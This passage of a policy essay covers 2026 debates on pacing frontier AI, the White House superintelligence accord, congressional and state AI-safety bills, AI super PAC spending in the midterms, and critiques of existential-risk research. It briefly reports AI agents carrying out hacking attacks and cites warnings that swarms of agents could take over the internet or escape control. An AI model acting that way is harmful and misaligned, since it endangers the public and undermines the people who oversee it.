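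OpenAI endorsed the idea. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. None of this is a request to bypass Congress, although the executive branch could do much of the work, such as research and diplomacy, without a new law.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He wrote that companies had to start slowing the rate at which they improved their models, because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He did not want them to stop training. He proposed three steps:

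1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
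3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also argued that because laws take time, companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was therefore asking for legislation as well as private rules. This carries some risk, since a legislature that acts after the industry may find it easier to copy the industry's standards than to write its own.

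Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names OpenAI's signatory as its co-founder Greg Brockman, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman.) The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of all of this.

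Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories conceded only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

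The accord was the clearest case of rule-making without the legislature, and President Trump, who opposed regulation, was one of the people responsible for it. Voters had elected him but none of the executives, and have no direct way to punish a company that picks a lenient auditor. But the accord takes no power away from Congress, which can replace it with a law.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

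### The speed argument

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were too slow. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, he wrote, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He granted that governments often have good reason to move slowly, because their powers are so grave.

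The strongest version of the argument, the one that critics fear, goes like this:

1. AI systems capable of catastrophic harm may arrive within a few years.
2. Rules will prevent the harm only if they are in force before those systems arrive.
3. Legislatures usually need several years to pass a law and bring it into force.
4. So ordinary legislation will probably come too late.
5. If ordinary legislation will come too late, people outside the legislature should make the rules.
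6. So people outside the legislature should make the rules.

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the third premise. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 1,930 days later. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days. At that rate, the period contains

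$$\frac{1{,}930}{196.5} \approx 9.8 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{9.8} \approx 900.$$

A time horizon of one minute would have grown to about 15 hours while the law was on its way.

Time horizon is a limited measure. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless where failure has serious consequences. A longer horizon also does not directly measure danger. The rate has changed too, with METR finding a doubling time of only 89 days for the period since 2024, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

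The result also depends heavily on the dates chosen. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote them mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Companies had to comply from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. About 980 days passed between ChatGPT's release and that deadline, enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase instead of a 900-fold one. That is still a large increase, but the episode shows that legislators can rewrite a bill while the technology is changing, which a count from proposal to enforcement does not reflect.

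### Bills in Congress by December 2026

In the United States, the demand to control the pace of AI went from an open letter into a bill in about four months. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would let a federal office limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three serious bills on advanced AI. The other two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for testing, and MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

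The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is time, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. That is nearly three doublings at METR's long-run rate and about six at the rate since 2024. But the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. Congress can therefore grant a narrow power at once and leave the detailed rules for later, which weakens premise 5, the step from slow legislation to rule by outsiders.

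Some of the delay comes from political conflict rather than slow institutions. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain even after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

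Reorganising committees might end disputes over which one handles AI, but it would not settle a disagreement about whether AI needs strict rules. An advocate who bypasses a legislature because its members disagree is overriding one side of a political argument, and can't justify that by citing slow procedures.

Most of the advocates stop at premise 4. Amodei wants a law modelled on American aviation regulation, under which qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk and the government could block dangerous ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a bill that would also limit self-improving AI and the pace of development. Amodei added that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and Mowshowitz discusses that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

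Mowshowitz supports much of this outline but doubts that the required risk reports and tests would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He also writes that evaluators embedded in the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the voluntary route also has delays.

### The knowledge argument

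A legislature could act quickly and still pass a bad law because its members didn't understand AI. Understanding it may also be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand why they behave as they do.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has made the best-known recent case for epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that a defendant could fairly refuse to accept a conviction by a jury that ignored the evidence, and that citizens likewise have a right not to be subject to political decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He says most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, since a single vote almost never changes the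 result. He therefore defends epistocracy if it would work better than democracy in practice. One version would give extra votes to people who pass a test. Another would keep universal suffrage but let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws.

David Estlund had already replied to this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment a patient needs, but cannot impose it on a competent patient who refuses. Estlund calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Any test used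 to identify experts, such as education, may also select a group with shared biases that nobody has yet noticed.

Brennan can reply that he doesn't need to show that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, only that incompetence takes the right away, as it does with the careless jury. This argument is stronger, since people can more easily agree that a juror slept through the trial than agree on who the best juror is. It helps less with AI policy. A senator who listens to the evidence and concludes that the danger is exaggerated hasn't been careless, and calling her incompetent would assume that she is wrong, which is the question in dispute.

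Few of the appeals are epistocratic in Brennan's sense. The researchers who signed them were trying to persuade governments, and the aviation-style agency that Amodei wants would get its power from a statute that Congress could amend. A body that Congress could not easily change would need a much stronger defence. The first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence comes closest to being an exception. If a large majority of voters wanted superintelligence but scientists were still divided about its safety, the statement's terms would keep the ban in place. Scientists could not lift it alone, since they would also need public support, but they would hold something close to Brennan's veto. A legislature that adopted the ban by ordinary law could still remove the condition later.

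Ignorance can also be a reason to wait before writing detailed rules. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody, including Anthropic, knew precisely what form the risks would take. Detailed rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws inform legislators and the public while leaving the power to decide with legislatures.

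### Expert disagreement and the judgement of urgency

Both arguments are weaker when experts disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, publicly rejected the 2023 pause letter that Bengio signed. Amodei, who thinks the danger is serious, wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak. He compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to learning human psychology from bacteria. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, who is more worried, replies that Amodei has not explained why he believes Anthropic can build AI systems safely.

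Experts disagreed about AI risk in 2023, so a Congress that deferred to them would first have had to choose which ones to follow. Expert advice can still be useful when experts disagree. LeCun's dissent does not prove that AI is safe, and legislators regularly have to act on divided advice, but it is still up to them to decide which risk to accept.

Another problem is that the people who declare the emergency would often gain influence from it. Amodei predicts that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He also runs a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he writes that companies like his need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. His forecast is still better than most because it has a date, and outsiders can check it between March and September 2027,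 though by then it would be too late to act on it.

Some constitutions deal with this problem by putting time limits on emergency powers. In South Africa, a declared state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it, and later extensions need a larger majority. Legislators could likewise make emergency powers over AI expire unless renewed by a vote, and could get evidence from evaluators whom the companies do not choose. This would still fail if a majority refused to believe good evidence, as would any democratic procedure.

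State legislators have also concluded that AI is urgent. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot". Unlike the signatories of an open letter, they had to answer to voters for that judgement.

### Whether a pause protects democratic choice

Some supporters of a pause say that this would help democracy by giving it time. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI, with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good legislation. He modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which put its demand on state ballots and got a non-binding resolution through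 the House of Representatives. Amodei makes a similar but milder argument that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

The case is that a legislature can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but may be unable to regain control of an escaped AI system or reverse a seizure of power. Amodei warns, for instance, that a government with an automated drone army could enforce unlawful orders that human soldiers would have refused. Not regulating is also a choice, and it leaves company executives to decide for everyone else.

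This argument has good replies. A long pause could delay medicines, and the deaths of people waiting for them would also be irreversible. If China continued alone, voters in democracies might have less control over AI than they do now. Saying that nobody has authorised current development is also misleading, since Trump won an election and has refused to slow it down. His opponents can reasonably answer that one election victory is not consent to every risk, and that Congress has its own mandate to decide.

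The argument from democratic choice supports a pause enacted by a legislature much better than one agreed between companies. A statutory pause would have public terms, and its opponents could campaign to repeal it. A later Congress could repeal even the permanent ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders. Executives who agreed privately to slow down could start again whenever they liked, and voters who disagreed with the pace would have no vote on it.

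## State AI laws and the 2026 United States elections

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by late 2026, so the first binding American rules on catastrophic risk came from California and New York, where AI-safety groups had campaigned for them. Investors who wanted lighter rules backed efforts in Congress to override the states, then spent heavily on congressional elections, and AI-safety donors responded with their own election spending. An election can give someone authority to act, which a fellowship or an open letter cannot. In November 2026 many candidates who favoured regulation won, and some claimed a mandate to restrain the industry.

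### From liability to disclosure

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The others were Encode Justice, a youth-led group since renamed Encode AI, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power.

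The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
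- hire an independent auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke these rules. OpenAI, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

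AI-safety groups sponsored SB 1047, which both houses passed by wide margins in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters could reply that dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models.

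Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's annual audits, shutdown requirement and general duty to take reasonable care.

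New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53, and she signed the bill that December. According to the Los Angeles Times, the signed law requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and to report incidents promptly.

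### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier investigated RAND's part in the Biden order, rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

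The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after a compromise with Blackburn failed. Blackburn was worried that the ban would block state laws that protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices. Republican governors objected to the loss of state power. The vote is good evidence that senators were unwilling to block state laws without a federal replacement, though it is little evidence that they shared the advocates' fear of catastrophe.

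The dispute over state AI laws continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Congress could still override them with a federal law, so both sides had a reason to care about the next Congress.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the network that wanted a single set of national AI rules, came first. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, dates it to August 2025 and puts its initial funds at around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The Texas Tribune (2026) also names Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as a backer. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though OpenAI's global policy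 chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

A central super PAC collects the money and passes most of it on to other committees, including Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. According to a filing summarised in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*, the central committee had received about $76 million by 14 October 2026 and paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. It reported no advertising for or against candidates in its own name.

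The organisers copied Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $40 million supporting the opponent of Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and Brown lost. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI-safety group, said legislators in both parties were afraid that the AI industry would do the same.

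Fairshake's advertisements focused on whatever voters cared about and left out cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future did much the same with AI. In Texas, an American Mission advertisement promoted Chris Gober to Republican primary voters as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in a line about investing in it to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

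Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in response. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Their network has an advocacy non-profit, Public First Action, and two super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about state laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override them, while Public First Action opposes any federal freeze on them that lacks adequate federal protections.

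Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and Gage puts the company's total by November at $40 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using this money on elections, and a spokesman for the group said it was for educating the public about AI policy. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million, and some Anthropic researchers also gave to the super PACs. It is therefore slightly wrong to say that Anthropic paid for the network's campaign advertisements, but the condition matters less than it seems to, because a non-profit with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections.

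Outsiders cannot tell how much it did so, because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a non-profit gives, the filing may name only the non-profit. Defending Our Values, for example, reported an early $50,000 from Public First Action. A forum post from earlier in the campaign, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, could not trace any of the $3.48 million that the network's super PACs had spent by then to its original source. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X are among the donors, which may be true, but voters cannot verify it. This lack of disclosure is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more open.

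Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the researcher Molly White says the political fight mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were preparing to go public. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, and a law that makes its rivals publish safety plans adds little to its work if it already publishes its own. There is less support in the laws it backed for the charge, common in the Trump administration, that it wants to keep out newcomers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts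 most start-ups from them. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers. The Campaign Legal Center goes further and treats donors on both sides as one small group who profit from AI and are buying influence over its regulation.

### Alex Bores's primary

Bores, a former Palantir data scientist, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers central Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the primary usually goes to Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target.

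One of its early advertisements warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state AI rules, but most of what followed was about Bores himself. Mailings attacked his work at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores answered that he had left because of the ICE work, and pointed out that Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was helping to pay for the attacks. Other advertisements brought up the $100,000 that a super PAC funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had spent to support Bores in 2022. Public First's side presented him as the computer engineer who had written the RAISE Act, so this race was one of the few places where voters heard much about AI regulation.

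Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge, working from federal records, gives $21.3 million for the two networks together, which would put Public First closer to $13 million. Two allied super PACs had added about $3.7 million by mid-June: You Can Push Back, launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. Altogether, the AI groups spent roughly $25 million to $27 million on the primary, and Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one.

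He lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, who wrote a state AI law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters who preferred him were not necessarily rejecting it. The result is also weak evidence of whether the attacks worked, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race. He had been near the top of the polls in a crowded field, and the early attacks seem mostly to have made him better known. Fortune (2026) concluded that after 35 elections AI companies were getting very little for their money.

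White had suggested before the vote that the real purpose was deterrence. She argued that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use its victory to threaten other candidates. Leading the Future won but came out weaker. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Voters have no direct way to sanction a super PAC's donors, but OpenAI's employees were able to put pressure on Brockman. NDTV Profit also reports that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

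### What happened in November

Both networks then spent much less on advertising for and against candidates. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, two-fifths of it into the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published those figures. Public First backed 17 and 10 won. The difference in success rates (85% against 59%) mostly reflects which races they chose, since Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. Gage finds that Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her opponent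 "Data Center Darline," won the race.

Public First's results split by party. Its winners included two Democrats who had written state AI laws, Wiener in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Rutinel's 2024 law was mostly about discrimination by automated systems, which suggests that the network did not require its candidates to share its concern with catastrophe. Four of its Republicans lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, while Senator Pete Ricketts held his seat in Nebraska.

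Two populist groups ran their own campaigns: Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI-industry employees, and Tomorrow Together, which a former aide to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps to lead. Both want to make AI-industry money a liability for politicians who accept it. Together they opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost to Sherrod Brown, a former senator whom crypto money had helped to defeat two years earlier. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats, so these losses are weak evidence that the groups made a difference.

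Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. These were the country's most direct votes on AI, but they were about land, electricity and water, so they do not show whether voters want the government to audit advanced models.

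### How much the networks spent

Published totals for the AI groups range from $72.3 million to more than $180 million, mostly because the sources counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker, 6 November | Federal filings of spending for or against candidates by AI committees, including populist ones | $72.3 million |
| Stan, from Molly White's tracker | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
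| NDTV Profit | Public First's own figure of more than $63 million, plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future | more than $117 million |
| Campaign Legal Center, 29 September | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent them | more than $180 million |

The gap between $72.3 million and $117 million is the hardest to explain. The lower figure includes $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, about half of what NDTV Profit reports for that network. It also includes $44.4 million from safety and populist groups together, at least $18.6 million less than Public First claims for itself alone.

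Part of the gap probably comes from spending that federal filings do not record as spending on candidates. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker covers independent expenditures in federal elections by a selected list of committees. This excludes staff, polling and general advertising about AI policy, which is what Public First Action may buy with Anthropic's money. It also excludes state races, such as the one in which Leading the Future spent $2 million or more to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida. Committees created late in the campaign can also cause confusion. For the South Carolina race, Gage found $3.2 million in the filings, while NDTV Profit reported $4.1 million and Stan reported $4.8 million.

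Transfers between committees create the opposite risk. Leading the Future's central committee passed $47 million to other committees, and adding that sum to what they then spent would count some of the money twice. The tracker's total is therefore the best measure of money spent openly on federal candidates. The groups' own figures are a better guide to the size of the whole effort, but they are harder to check. Committees had until 3 December to file post-election reports, which could raise the lower figure but would still not identify Public First Action's donors.

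Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the Leading the Future network said it had raised more than $140 million. That figure included affiliated groups, and NDTV Profit describes it as money committed, which is not the same as money received. Six months later, the central committee's own receipts were little more than half that amount.

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than the largest of these totals. The crypto industry's Fairshake spent $166 million.

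### What voters thought about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey that the Los Angeles Times cited in February, 58% of Americans were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Other surveys suggest that AI matters little to how people vote. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their choice for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. In several of NBC's exit polls they came last, below the cost of living and corruption.

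These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living might also call data centres a major factor if she blames them for her electricity bill. The 56% figure combines AI with data centres, so it does not show how many voters had advanced AI in mind.

In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres an important factor were more likely to vote for the Democrat. An exit poll cannot show whether the issue won votes for Democrats or whether people who were already voting Democratic adopted it as one more complaint about the other side.

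### Whether the result was a mandate

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some Democrats in Congress took their victories as a mandate to act against the technology companies. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, wanted protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised the companies many subpoenas. Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

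An election can give a government the right to act on a policy even if few people voted because of it. Democrats won control of both chambers, so they have the right to legislate on AI within the normal limits. But Casar and Carson made the stronger claim that voters had chosen regulation, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The national swing to the Democrats is the biggest difficulty in judging whether voters rewarded support for stricter AI rules. Public First chose candidates from both parties who it thought would support such rules. If voters rewarded that position, the Republicans it chose should have done better than other Republicans in similar districts. The published results show only that most of the prominent ones lost. Comparing their margins with those of Republicans the network did not support would be more useful than counting wins, and it might still show an advantage too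 small to save them. In July, before the swing was clear, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no candidate who was definitively winning or losing because of AI alone.

Most of the networks' advertisements also gave voters no AI policy to approve. One, aimed at Utah Republicans and funded with AI money, quoted Trump as saying that Celeste Maloy would "never let you down". Maloy has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First spent more than $950,000 supporting her because of her work on AI. Her voters may like that bill, but the advertisement was not about it. This is ordinary campaigning and breaks no promise, but the donors cannot cite the votes it won as support for their policies.

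The case for a mandate is stronger in a few races. Rutinel put his record on AI laws at the centre of his campaign in Colorado's 8th district, so voters there knew what they were voting for. New York's 12th district had the most open argument about AI in the country, but Lasher and Bores both wanted safety rules, so the result could not show whether voters wanted them too.

Voters also mostly feared immediate harms. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes voters who wanted candidates to protect the jobs, homes and time they already had. But Jon Ossoff, who easily won re-election to the Senate from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own product might cause human extinction. The hacking incidents of 2026 had also made loss of control easier to imagine. These are still fears about what AI might do to people now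 alive, and advocates would be wrong to present them as consent to large sacrifices for future generations.

Winning candidates can also break with the donors who paid for their advertisements. After Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on Donalds, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These cases weaken the idea that the money bought votes in Congress, though blocking legislation takes fewer allies than passing it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need the signature of a president who opposes it, or enough votes to override his veto.

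Both networks plan to spend again in 2028, and the Democratic Party has already tried to limit their influence. In November, its national committee presented a rule requiring presidential candidates who want to join the party's debates to denounce certain super PAC and non-profit advertisements that support them or attack their Democratic rivals. The committee cannot stop the groups from buying the advertisements. The rule also exempts campaigns that deal only with public policy, the kind of work that Anthropic's donations to Public First Action are meant to fund.

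## The dispute over whose values guide existential-risk research

Many of the warnings that advocates took to Washington, and later to voters, came out of existential-risk studies, a small academic field that investigates how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects. In late 2021 two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, published a long criticism of it, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argued that the field had built one group's moral outlook into its basic concepts, and that a narrow circle of scholars and donors should not choose which risks humanity takes. Their revised version, a 2024 book chapter with the same title, makes largely the same case.

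### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to use technology to become beings with longer, happier and more intelligent lives. Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so an extra happy life counts equally no matter who lives it or when.

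Together these views make the future look enormously valuable, because it could contain vast numbers of people with much better lives than ours. Cremer and Kemp's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers helped to found the field. He considered a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will one day exist, and a reduction in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. With those figures, the expected gain in lives is

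$$0.01 \times 10^{54} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{32}.$$

Bostrom put the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. The inputs imply a larger number, but either far exceeds the population of the Earth. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, because a tiny chance of a huge benefit outweighs almost any certain good. Cremer and Kemp add that nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities reliably, so the precise-looking answer mostly reflects the author's assumptions.

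They describe the approach as an ideal type and accept that few writers hold every part of it. They are also less hostile to it than the label they gave it suggests. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that they were both longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind.

### Values inside the definition

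Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. He took desirable development to mean reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is physically feasible. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, a billion years of equal and sustainable human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would be fairly content with the future without major technological progress.

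The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential". He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it. Ord's defenders can answer that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, whatever else they value. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but people agree much less about which stable societies would be dystopias, or whether a permanent end to technological progress would be a disaster.

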